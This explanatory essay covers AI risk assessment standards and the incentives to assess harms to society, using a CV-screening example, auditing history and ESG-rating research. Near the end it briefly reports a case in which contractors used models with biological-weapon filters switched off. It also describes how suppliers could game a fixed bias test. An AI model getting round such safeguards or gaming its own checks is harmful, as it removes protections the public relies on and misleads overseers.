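# Agreed standards for AI risk assessment and the incentives to assess risks to society

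## What is an AI risk assessment, and who carries it out?

An AI risk assessment is the process of identifying the harms that an AI system could cause, estimating how likely and how severe they are, and judging whether they are acceptable. Companies and governments use the results to decide whether to build, buy or release a system, and on what conditions. Environmental planners, banks and data protection officers assessed risks and impacts long before AI developers did. Canada's government has required its own agencies to assess automated decision systems since April 2020, European Union law now requires several kinds of assessment, and the largest AI companies have committed to assessing their most capable models. Decisions about whether systems costing billions of dollars can be deployed now depend on such assessments, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus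 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities.

Assessors do not agree on what an assessment must contain, and few organisations gain anything by studying harms to society as a whole. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of the available methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued that effective assessment needs both consensus on standards and incentives to assess risks to society.

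### Risk, harm and impact

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 100,000 job applications a year and buys software to sort them. The software reads each CV, scores it out of 100 and passes the top fifth to human recruiters. Its supplier trained it on the CVs of people the chain hired over the past ten years. The software might mark people down for gaps in employment, which would particularly disadvantage parents, carers and people with long-term illnesses. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) warns employers about this effect in screening tools.

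An impact is any outcome the software might have, good or bad, so both quicker replies to applicants and unfair rejections count. A risk is a possible bad outcome, and a harm is a bad outcome that has occurred. The Ada Lovelace Institute found these to be the usual meanings, though writers often use the words interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines risk more exactly, as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. It uses "hazard" for an event or activity that could cause harm, which here would be the automatic scoring of CVs.

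Probability and severity do not always combine into one useful number. For example, suppose 10,000 of the applicants have a gap in employment, and the software would pass 12% of them, against 20% of applicants overall. About 800 people a year would then miss an interview they would have got at the overall rate. If the assessors put the chance of this flaw at one in two, the expected loss is 400 interviews a year. If the chance of a leak of all 100,000 CVs is one in a hundred, the expected loss is 1,000 private records. The two figures are in different units, so somebody has to decide how many private records are worth an interview before the risks can be compared.

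### Assessment, evaluation and audit

An impact assessment is a structured study of how a system will affect people or society, for better or worse, and teams usually begin it before the system is in use. A risk assessment covers only the harms and adds a judgement about what is acceptable. An evaluation is narrower than both and tests only what a model can do or tends to do. For example, the supplier could write 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year gap, run them through the software and compare the scores. A difference of six points would be evidence for a risk assessment, but the assessment would also need an estimate of how many of the chain's real applicants would lose interviews, and a judgement about how many lost interviews are too many.

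Evaluations also miss things. The Singapore AI Safety Institute points out that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Bengio and colleagues write that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be, which they call an "evaluation gap".

An organisation needs to set an acceptance criterion in advance. This is the level of risk above which it must reduce the risk or not proceed. For example, the chain might decide before any test that no group's pass rate may be more than two percentage points below the overall rate. The software would fail this criterion because one group's pass rate is 12% and the overall rate is 20%.

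An audit checks a system, or the processes around it, against stated criteria. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* lists regulation, standards, ethical guidelines and an organisation's own values as possible criteria. Auditors might compare pass rates between groups of applicants, or search the chain's files to see whether it ran the tests its policy requires. Definitions differ on who may carry out an audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes audits as external scrutiny, usually of a system already in use, while Bengio and colleagues also count internal audits. "Assurance" covers all the ways of measuring a system's trustworthiness and communicating the result.

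Bogen (2025) observed in *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, that people often use "audit", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) interchangeably. Bogen suggests asking instead what the exercise is for, how broad its questions are and how independent its assessors are. A broad exercise, such as an open workshop with job seekers, can reveal a barrier that nobody had foreseen. The narrower test with 500 pairs of CVs cannot do that, but it gives the chain a definite figure to act on.

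### The five components

Most of the methods that the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed share five components, beginning with risk identification. A team works through prompts, often in a workshop. The prompts may be based on a list of human rights, the field where the system will be used, or scenarios such as failure and misuse. The risks a team lists depend heavily on who takes part. The supermarket's recruiters would probably think first of missing good candidates. A parent returning to work would think of the employment gap, and a blind applicant might ask whether the application form works with a screen reader.

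The team then ranks the risks by likelihood, size, scope and the people they affect. Some methods produce scores and others describe priorities in words, but both rely on judgement. In the Canadian government's process, the project team makes that judgement. The Ada Lovelace Institute designed a process for England's National Health Service in which a panel of patients, doctors and nurses takes part. The supermarket's managers might rank the leak of CVs first because it would make the news, while a panel of applicants might start with the 800 interviews.

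The next step is to plan how to mitigate the risks. The chain could have the supplier remove employment dates from the data, or ask recruiters to read some CVs themselves. In one of the UK government's illustrative cases, a buyer learns from an audit that a CV-scoring system may disadvantage disabled applicants. It buys the system anyway, but sends everyone who declares a disability to a manual review. This depends on applicants declaring a disability, so the buyer also has to tell them about the software and the alternative. If a risk is too great, the plan should include the option of abandoning the system.

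Monitoring involves deciding when to reassess the system, which may be at a stage of development, at a regular interval or whenever the system changes significantly. It is hard to say how much change is significant, so many methods also include a fixed date for reassessment. In another of the UK government's cases, an assessment that ended at the purchase would have missed a drop in a ranking tool's performance. The tool performs 20% worse in the buyer's pilot than in the supplier's demonstration because the buyer labels its data differently.

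The last step is communication. Canada publishes completed assessments on a public portal. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that private companies are inconsistent about whether they disclose that an assessment took place and how much they reveal. For the supermarket, communication includes telling applicants that software will score them, since people who do not know that software influenced a decision cannot contest it.

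### A risk to whom?

Every component of the assessment depends on whose losses it counts. The employment-gap flaw would not reduce the number of interviews, because the software would still pass 20,000 people and the 800 interviews would go to other applicants. The chain might therefore see nothing wrong with its recruitment.

| Who bears the loss | What they stand to lose | Where the loss might show |
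|---|---|---|
| The supermarket chain | Good candidates, money in legal claims, reputation | Complaints, lawsuits, vacancies that stay open |
| One applicant | An interview, a job and its pay | Possibly nowhere, if the rejection comes without a reason |
| The labour market as a whole | Fair access to work, and variety in whom employers hire | Employment figures across many employers, over years |

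Job seekers can be worse off even when each employer's figures stay the same. Suppose someone applies to five chains, each of which rejects four applicants in five. If the chains judge independently, the chance that all five reject this person is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. If they all use the same software with the same settings, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all, and the chance rises to 80%. Each chain still rejects 80% of its applicants, so someone assessing each chain separately could find nothing wrong. Real employers adjust their settings, so the true figure would probably fall between 33% and 80%, but nobody could work it out from one employer's records.

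A societal-level risk is a possible harm to institutions, groups or shared conditions that can't be measured by any single user's loss. It often builds up from many systems and uses. It is also often what economists call an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than the one who makes the decision. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis of EU rules by the National Board of Trade Sweden, examines such effects from lawful AI systems whose influence builds up gradually across a population and is therefore hard to trace to one company or one breach of the law.

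*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) argues that harm to society is more than a large number of harms to individuals, using the example of a biased facial recognition system. A person the system discriminates against suffers individual harm. The people of colour it discriminates against suffer collective harm, which is the sum of their individual harms. Everyone, whatever their skin colour and whether or not the system ever scans them, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and Smuha calls damage to that interest societal harm. "Societal-level risk" is a somewhat wider term than "societal harm" because it also includes harms to groups.

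A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or damage from which a society could hardly recover. Catastrophic risk overlaps with societal-level risk. A pandemic started with the help of an AI model would be both, whereas a slow narrowing of access to work would be societal but not catastrophic. Assessing the two can also require different evidence. Developers can test a single model for dangerous biological knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Testing a single model, however, would not have revealed the effect of five employers using the same software.

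The meaning of "systemic risk" depends on the source. In the EU's AI Act, it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks). The Digital Services Act, another EU law, applies the term to risks from very large online platforms and search engines. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, which is close to societal-level risk.

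### Who does what

In a first-party assessment, the developer assesses its own system; in a third-party assessment, an organisation independent of the developer does. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, add a second party, an outside assessor under contract to the company it assesses, but concede that the line between second and third parties is often unclear in practice. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy & Technology, September 2026) uses "third-party" broadly enough to cover auditors, private organisations that certify models, and government bodies that test them.

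The supermarket's supplier knows how it trained the software, and the chain knows the jobs and the applicants, so neither can assess the system well alone. The UK government advises buyers to ask for the supplier's assessments and to carry out their own impact assessment, once before choosing a product and again before using it. Outsiders are independent but may lack access. Even so, the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that civil society groups, academics and companies working without the developer's permission produced many of the best-known assessments. Its examples include research by The Markup, a US news organisation, into the transfer of sensitive medical data to Facebook.

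Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write specifications that assessors can follow. Regulators enforce the law; in Britain the Information Commissioner's Office covers data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission covers discrimination. All these organisations, along with the researchers and civil society groups who use or challenge the results, make up the assessment ecosystem.

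A standard is a documented, agreed specification of terms, process, measurement or competence, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For example, a standard could specify how to run the paired-CV test and which differences to report. A testing firm could apply it to the supplier's software and issue a certificate, which is a statement that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. To judge whether the testing firm is reliable, the supermarket could check for accreditation, which is formal recognition that an assessor or certifier is competent and impartial. In the UK, a national body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, grants accreditation.

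AI risk assessment needs several kinds of standards. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021), a UK government team, listed performance or safety standards for the system, certification standards, audit standards for what to measure and how, and professional standards for the people who do the work. If the performance or safety standards are vague, a certificate gives little assurance about the system, even when the certifier is competent.

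British employers have legal duties whether or not their software is certified. They must make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, and they must consult the Information Commissioner's Office if a data protection assessment reveals high risks that they cannot reduce. EU law connects standards to legal duties more closely through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU officially publishes the reference to such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers.

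### The 2023 report

*AI assurance?* was a desk review that drew on keyword searches of academic and policy literature, leads from practitioners, and draft laws available in English, mainly British and European ones. It described ten methods, some in regular use and others only proposed. Such a review is good evidence of what the methods prescribe but weaker evidence of how assessors behave. It cannot show that a common standard would make AI systems safer, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendations rest partly on judgement.

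There was no consensus on standards for AI risk and impact assessment, or even a common vocabulary. Canada's method was a questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation, which agencies had to complete at the start of design and again before deployment. Google commissioned the consultancy BSR to carry out a human rights impact assessment of a tool for recognising celebrities in images. BSR assessed the tool once, before launch, on hypothetical uses, and published an executive summary. Both exercises count as assessments, despite these differences. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that until standards are agreed, any developer can claim to have done an assessment, and the public cannot know what it involved. The institute thought the lack of agreement was understandable because the methods were still being tested.

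Later work suggests that the problem continued after the trials. In 2025, Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 15 professionals and experts, still described assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, reported that the institute also concluded that the UK government lacked ways to measure whether its AI oversight worked.

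The 2023 report suggested that governments encourage assessments by mandating them, making them a condition of public contracts or of access to public data, or offering prizes for good methods. Governments could also support published case studies, guidance for particular sectors, and training for the staff who would carry out assessments. The report said that regulators needed more money and powers to investigate, and that outside assessors needed access to data and technical information. The Ada Lovelace Institute called for urgent government action on standards, in coordination with other countries. It also recorded a concern that technical standards bodies, if left to settle the details, might lack the necessary mix of skills and have no accountability to the communities that AI systems affect.

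## Why does an assessment need an agreed standard?

Agreed standards matter when people who did not do an assessment have to rely on it, such as the supermarket chain that buys the software, an auditor who checks the supplier, or a judge who decides whether the supplier took enough care. An assessment can still be useful without an agreed standard. A team that runs 500 pairs of CVs through the supermarket's software will find the employment-gap flaw whether or not anyone else tests software the same way. The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for standards combines several claims about the people who rely on assessments, and each calls for a different kind of agreement.

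### Why careful work may earn no reward

Suppose two suppliers offer the supermarket similar software. One spent £200,000 on its risk assessment and the other £5,000. Each hands over a 20-page summary that rates the risk of unfair rejection as "low". The summaries use different terms, cover different risks and report different tests, so the supermarket cannot tell which supplier did the thorough assessment.

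Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to explain what can happen in such a market. Sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons"), while buyers know only the average quality. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. If buyers could see each car's quality, every car could sell at a price that suited both sides. But if they can't, all cars must have the same price, p, and owners offer only the cars that are worth p or less to them. The average quality on offer is then p/2. Buyers value such a car at 0.75p (1.5 times p/2), which is less than the price, so nobody buys, whatever the price is.

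Software would probably still sell, but the same reasoning could drive out careful assessments. Suppose the chain would pay £300,000 extra for software with a thorough assessment and £10,000 extra for software with a cursory one. If it believes that half of all assessments are thorough, it will offer the average, £155,000, for either. The careful supplier, whose assessment cost £200,000, loses £45,000, while the careless one, whose assessment cost £5,000, gains £150,000. Once careful suppliers cut back, the chain learns to expect cursory assessments and offers only £10,000, which is too little to cover a thorough one. If the chain could tell the two apart, it would pay the careful supplier the full £300,000, leaving that supplier £100,000 better off.

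*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that responsible developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, pay more for safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost. This is a prediction from economic theory, and readers can ask whether other remedies would work before accepting it.

Akerlof described several remedies, including guarantees and brand names. Disappointed customers stop buying a brand, so an assessor with a good name might also have reason to be careful. This only works if customers discover the fault. The supermarket would fill its interview places either way, so it might never learn that its assessor had missed something. A guarantee is similarly weak because the supplier and the chain would first have to agree on what counts as a failure. A third remedy, licensing, already involves a standard, since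 somebody has to decide what a licensed practitioner must know.

The model also assumes that buyers want good cars. It explains why a chain that would pay for a careful assessment might not get one. It does not help with harms to job seekers across the whole labour market, because the chain might pay nothing for a study of those harms even if it could easily recognise a good one. A standard can help buyers recognise careful work, but this is useful only if someone wants that work.

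### Auditors, regulators and courts

Without shared criteria, an auditor can check a company against its own policies, but these may require very little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose only claim is that it thought about safety before releasing a system. The CV supplier might have a policy of "testing for bias before every release", and an auditor could truthfully confirm that it does so even if each test involved only ten CVs. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria that were detailed enough for an audit.

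Courts can decide negligence cases without a written standard by asking whether a company took reasonable care. But if companies' practices vary widely, none of them can know in advance how much testing is enough. A company that uses AI in good faith may learn only after someone is harmed that a court considers its decision negligent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recognised audits would let companies show beforehand that they are taking care. They write that legislation does not yet solve the problem because it generally requires developers to have some safety policy but specifies little about what the policy must achieve.

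Detailed criteria encourage box-ticking. According to Goodhart's law, people who have to meet a target focus on it and neglect its purpose. If a standard required paired CVs with two-year gaps, a supplier could adjust its software to ignore two-year gaps but still mark down three-year ones. Financial auditing has this problem despite its long experience. The US body that inspects auditors has repeatedly raised concerns that checklist work could miss larger problems.

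Loose criteria are no safer, because a company can shop around for an auditor who will give the opinion it wants. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the evidence that every audit must contain, while leaving auditors free to choose further tests and widen their inquiry as they go. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their computer systems, already work this way. They follow published standards but also look for weaknesses that nobody has listed. An auditor of the CV software could run the required test and then try gaps of other lengths. The supplier could still game the required test, but it could not prepare for every other test an auditor might choose.

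Even a good standard changes little if companies can ignore it. In the 2025 essay *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that frontier AI needs standards for safety and security, incentives for developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. He defines a standard as a detailed, shared account of what counts as "safe and secure enough", like the limits on contaminants in food. The incentives could be fines, conditions in government contracts or lower insurance premiums. Evidence could come from published information, outside assessors or whistleblowers with legal protection.

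The three parts depend on one another. A regulator cannot fine a company for breaking a rule that does not exist, and an insurer cannot reward compliance that it cannot check. Without a standard, people can have the same evidence and disagree about what it means. If the chain published the 12% pass rate for applicants with employment gaps, its managers and critics could still disagree about whether 12% is too low. Brundage does not present the scheme as complete, since developers also need technical methods for making systems safe.

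### Five things to agree on

People who call for "a standard" may want agreement on any of five things.

| What people agree on | Example for the CV software | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Pass rate" means the share of all applicants whom the software sends to a recruiter | Anyone comparing two reports |
| Process | Every assessor covers a set list of risks, consults applicants and publishes the methods used | Buyers judging how careful an assessment was, and auditors |
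| Measurement | Testers use paired CVs with gaps of stated lengths, and report both scores and pass rates | Buyers comparing two systems |
| Acceptance criteria | No group's pass rate may be more than two percentage points below the overall rate | Regulators, and auditors who must pass or fail a system |
| Assessor competence | Assessors show that they know statistics and employment law | Anyone who cannot check the work |

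A buyer comparing two suppliers needs them to use the same terms and measurements. If one supplier calculates its pass rate from everyone who applied and the other leaves out people who gave up halfway through the form, their figures will differ even for identical software. Telling a careful assessment from a cursory one depends more on having an agreed process. A buyer who knows that every assessor should consult applicants will notice when a report doesn't mention consulting them.

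An agreed process is enough for an auditor who only has to confirm that the supplier was diligent. To declare the software itself acceptable, the auditor also needs an acceptance criterion. Similarly, a court might clear a supplier that did what careful suppliers do, but a regulator that wants to keep unfair software off the market has to specify how much unfairness is too much. Competence matters at every stage because rules do not remove the need for judgement. Brundage's definition of a standard is mainly about acceptance criteria, which are also where people's values are most likely to conflict.

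### Evidence from company sustainability ratings

Investors face a similar problem when they try to judge whether companies behave responsibly. Many buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, in which an agency scores a company on matters such as pollution, labour practices and corruption. The agencies have no common standard, and each decides what to cover and how to measure it. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, obtained six leading agencies' ratings and the 709 indicators behind them, then compared the agencies' scores for the 924 companies that all six had rated in 2014.

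The scores from pairs of ESG agencies had an average correlation of 0.54, with a range from 0.38 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. A company in one agency's top 10% could be below average at another. The six agencies together reached 0.55 on a measure of reliability, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, had a correlation of 0.99 in a rough calculation that Berg and colleagues made from data published in 1998.

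The three economists then worked out where the disagreement came from. They sorted the indicators into 64 categories, such as water and child labour, and averaged each agency's indicators in a category to get a score. From these scores they estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category, and their estimates reproduced the agencies' overall ratings closely. They could then separate three sources of disagreement:

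| Source of disagreement | What it means | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies judge the same category with different indicators | 56% |
| Scope | One agency covers a category that another leaves out | 38% |
| Weight | Agencies give the same category different importance | 6% |

For example, one agency might judge labour practices by how many workers leave, and another by how many take the company to court. The agencies also disagreed about some facts on the public record. Their scores on whether the same person is both chair and chief executive had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, two agencies tended to reach opposite conclusions.

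Part of the measurement problem may come from how agencies organise their work. An agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others, and this "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Berg and colleagues suggest that an analyst who handles everything about one company may form a general impression that influences each score. Another possible cause is that some agencies refuse a good score to any company that leaves a question blank, however well it performs. Agreed indicators would not stop an analyst's general impression from influencing the scores, which is one reason to have standards for assessors as well as for tests.

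The exact shares depend on the method. With broader categories, measurement accounted for 60% of the disagreement. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight contributed little in every version. If AI assessments are similar, a shared glossary and an agreed list of risks would help, but assessors who measured the same risk differently would still disagree a great deal.

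Agreed standards are only part of the reason credit ratings agree more closely than ESG ratings. Credit agencies all predict the chance that a borrower defaults, whereas people disagree about what responsible behaviour is. Credit agencies can also draw on company accounts, whose rules have converged over the past century. Some AI risks are more like default, since a leak of CVs either happens or does not. Fair access to work is closer to an ESG category, because people disagree about what is fair. Even assessors who agree closely may still be wrong, because those who share a method also share its mistakes.

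Berg and colleagues argue that disagreement between assessments weakens the rewards for improvement, because companies receive mixed signals about which improvements the market will value and so may invest too little in them. They did not measure this effect on investment, but the reasoning also applies to a software supplier that passes one assessment and fails another.

### Two assessors, one system

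Suppose the supermarket hires a consultancy to assess its CV software, and a charity for job seekers does its own assessment. Both score each risk from 0 (no concern) to 10 (severe), multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Both fail any system with a total above 5. They also give the same score to every risk they both cover.

| Risk | Score | Consultancy's weight | Charity's weight |
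|---|---|---|---|
| The chain misses good candidates | 2 | 50% | Not covered |
| CVs leak | 3 | 30% | 20% |
| People with employment gaps lose interviews | 8 | 20% | 40% |
| Many employers reject the same people | 7 | Not covered | 40% |
| **Total** | | **3.5** | **6.6** |

The consultancy passes the software and the charity fails it, though neither has made a mistake. The difference in scope alone would have caused this. If each had weighted its own three risks equally, the consultancy's total would have been 4.3 and the charity's 6.0. Different weights alone could also have caused it. If both had covered all four risks, but the consultancy had weighted them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and the charity 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, the totals would have been 4.0 and 6.1.

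The choice of measure can also reverse a verdict. The charity based its score of 8 for employment gaps on the difference in pass rates. If it had looked only at the six-point difference in the paired-CV test, it might have thought the flaw minor and scored it 3. The total would then have been 4.6, and the software would have passed.

A reader who saw only "pass" and "fail" would learn almost nothing from these assessments, but with the whole table they could find the reason for the disagreement and recalculate the totals with other weights. A standard could therefore provide much of its benefit by requiring assessors to publish their scope, measurements and weights, even if they never agree on a verdict.

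Adding up scores also lets a supplier make up for one harm by reducing another. Suppose the supplier improves the software's security, so the score for leaks falls from 3 to 1, but the software treats people with gaps in their CVs worse, and that score rises from 8 to 10, the top of the scale. The consultancy's total falls from 3.5 to 3.3, so the software appears to have improved. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), in *The Signal in the Noise*, describe the same weakness in ESG ratings, where a company could treat women worse and gay employees better and keep its overall score. A separate acceptance criterion for each risk prevents this. The CV software fails to meet the limit of two percentage points, however secure it is.

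### What to fix and what to leave open

Although they documented the confusion, the ESG researchers oppose standardising the ratings. They argue that a single official rating would entrench an imperfect measure, that companies would learn to manipulate it, and that researchers would lose the incentive to find a better one. For example, if a regulator measured discrimination by the share of women in management, a company could reach the required share and still treat women badly.

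They also doubt that anyone could agree on the weights, which express preferences. Suppose recruiters worry most about missed candidates, then leaks, then employment gaps. Security staff put leaks first, then gaps, then missed candidates, and applicants put gaps first, then missed candidates, then leaks. If the three groups vote on two risks at a time, missed candidates beat leaks and leaks beat gaps, but gaps beat missed candidates, so majority voting gives no ranking. Because of this problem, known as Condorcet's paradox, someone may have to decide whose preferences count in an official set of weights.

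Berg, Jay and colleagues propose standardising the information that companies disclose and requiring agencies to publish their methods and report in the same categories. They compare the current situation to phone chargers that do the same job but have different plugs. Agencies would still disagree after these changes, but their disagreements would be "divergence in opinion, not disagreement about facts".

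The danger of fixing a method too early is greater for AI than for ESG ratings. Brundage and colleagues point out that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. A test for software that scores CVs would be of little use for an AI agent that interviews applicants. They propose keeping a standard's goals stable and letting its methods change. For example, the standard could set the goal that a gap in employment should not keep a qualified person from getting an interview, and a separate guide that experts revise often could describe the current tests. They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when the system changes in ways that undermine them.

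Waiting for better methods also has drawbacks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that regulators who demand too much evidence before acting may neglect some risks entirely. It notes that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper proposes making evidence gathering the first aim of regulation. Requiring developers to disclose how they tested a system would serve this aim without committing anyone to a particular test.

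There is a good case for letting several methods compete. Berg, Jay and colleagues reported in 2023 that noise makes up more than 60% of an ESG score. By using other agencies' ratings to filter out the noise, researchers more than doubled their estimate of how strongly ESG performance is related to share returns, which they could not have done with one official rating. But competition alone did not make the agencies agree. The first ESG agency opened in 1983, and three decades later the average correlation between agencies' ratings was still only 0.54. Customers could not easily compare the agencies' methods, so better methods had little chance to win. For AI, several teams could assess the same system by different methods and publish their results in a common format.

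### Whether agreement comes first

Financial auditing began before there were common accounting rules. According to Brundage and colleagues, modern auditing emerged in the 19th century, when investors were sending large sums across borders, notably to build American railways. The rules for company accounts converged over the following century. Auditing and the rules developed together, as auditors learned from practice and from failures, and lawmakers and standard-setters changed the rules in response.

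Auditors had detailed rules long before their profession's most famous failure, the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about as much from advising the company ($27 million) as from auditing it ($25 million). Common rules had made accounts easier to compare, but they had not given Arthur Andersen enough reason to challenge its client. The US Congress responded to the collapse with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened the requirements for auditors' independence and created a body to inspect their work.

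Sometimes people can't agree on a standard until they can measure the problem. *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how oil and gas operations leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. The EU then required satellite-verified standards for fuel imports. Regulators could have agreed earlier that leaks were bad, but they could not have enforced a limit on leaks that nobody could see.

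These cases suggest that it is too strong to call agreement on measurement a "precondition". Assessors usually have to try several tests before they know which ones to adopt, and Brundage himself expects standards to develop closely alongside daily practice. Rules on competence also have to develop gradually, because an examiner cannot test whether assessors know the right methods until the profession has some idea what those methods are.

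An assessment mainly needs agreement on vocabulary and a minimum process. Assessors who use the same terms and disclose the same basic facts can learn from one another's work, and buyers can start to reward careful assessors. These agreements are also fairly easy to revise, so making them early is less risky.

A regulator cannot approve or ban a system without some acceptance criterion, but the criterion does not need worldwide agreement. A parliament can set a limit for its own country, and the supermarket can set one for its own recruitment today. The supermarket should set its limit before the test results arrive, because managers who already know the pass rate is 12% may find reasons to accept 12%.

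## How much agreement is there today?

As of late 2026, AI assessors share much of their vocabulary and the outline of an assessment process. They agree less on how to measure risks, and hardly at all on how much risk is acceptable or who is competent to judge it. Most of their agreements are voluntary, and the main international standards suit software with one purpose, such as the supermarket's CV sorter, better than frontier AI.

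*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and lists the questions that remain open. Scientists disagree about some of them. Others arise because frontier AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or because organisations know what to do and don't do it. More research would help with the scientific disagreements, but it would not make a developer carry out a step it already knows about.

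### Vocabulary

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a glossary of AI terms, and ISO publishes another for risk management. Even so, their standards define risk in two ways. ISO 31000, which covers every kind of organisation, defines it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people.

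The choice affects what an assessor looks for. The employment-gap flaw does not reduce the number of interviews the supermarket holds, so an assessor using ISO 31000 might record it only if the chain had made fair treatment one of its objectives. Under Guide 51, the assessor considers the people who could be harmed, whatever the chain's objectives, although the guide mainly concerns life and physical safety.

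### Process

Four ISO/IEC documents and one framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe how an organisation should manage AI risks.

| Document | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on identifying, analysing and reducing AI risks | Which tests to use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including risk and impact assessments | How much risk the organisation may accept |
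| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Guidance on when to do an impact assessment, whom to consider and what to record | Which results should stop a project |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Requirements for firms that certify organisations against 42001 | Whether a particular AI system is safe |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary guidance under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage | Risk tolerance |

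A company can obtain a certificate for meeting ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate would be evidence to the supermarket that a supplier assesses risks in an orderly way. A certified supplier could still sell software that passes only 12% of applicants with employment gaps, because the standard lets each organisation set its own limit on acceptable risk.

These documents agree on the order of work, which starts with defining the system's purpose and setting criteria, then largely follows the components described earlier. But Ziosi and colleagues found that the dimensions of an impact assessment, such as well-being, fairness and privacy, remain underspecified, so organisations are unsure which to apply. The documents also encourage consulting affected people, but systematic methods for this are scarce or little used.

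Frontier AI makes it harder to decide who should do each step. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to work out its role, for example as a producer, provider or customer. Suppose the CV supplier built its software on another company's general-purpose model, and the supermarket then trained it further on its own records. The supermarket is now partly a producer. If the software gives carers lower scores, the cause could lie with any of the three companies. There is no standard method for listing what each part depends on and who is responsible for how the parts work together.

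Ziosi and colleagues list seven open problems in setting the scope and objectives of risk management. They attribute four to poor implementation, three to conflict with established practice and none to a lack of scientific consensus. Their list is illustrative, so the exact numbers mean little, but a lack of scientific consensus does not seem to be the only obstacle for organisations at this stage of risk management.

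Governments have agreed on a similar outline. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) calls for assessments that are actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. This means an assessment should lead to proportionate safeguards, involve people the system may affect and continue after release. Assessors should document their methods well enough for outsiders to repeat the work.

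The statement qualifies several of these points with phrases such as "to the extent possible", and each member can still adapt its assessments and its trade-offs between risks and benefits. Two governments could therefore follow all six principles, study the same model and reach opposite decisions about its release.

### Measurement

Since the joint statement, the institutes have tested models together, including AI agents in 2025, largely to learn how the choice of method affects results. In December 2025 they renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Joint tests can show members where their methods differ, but they don't require any developer to adopt the better method.

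Developers mostly measure risk by testing capabilities. Some tests cover general skills such as mathematics. Others are closer to a particular harm, such as tests of how much more a model helps people make a dangerous biological agent than an internet search does. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a meeting of experts at Oxford, explains that such tests are popular because they are fairly simple and avoid the uncertainty of estimating how often harm will occur. But they can miss dangers when a model is strong at some tasks and weak at others, and they don't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

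The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical guidance for developers, including a preliminary taxonomy of tests for biological risks. The taxonomy can help two companies recognise whether they ran the same kind of test, but neither has to treat a given score as too dangerous.

Assessors also disagree about what they should measure. They usually assess one model at its release. METR (2026), a US non-profit that tests AI models, found regular assessments of a whole company more promising. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to examine a company's internal use of AI, its security and its decision-making, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

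Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a case in which contractors used the company's models without the filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. This went on for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A test of the public product could have missed the problem because it could have found the filters working perfectly there.

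### Acceptance criteria

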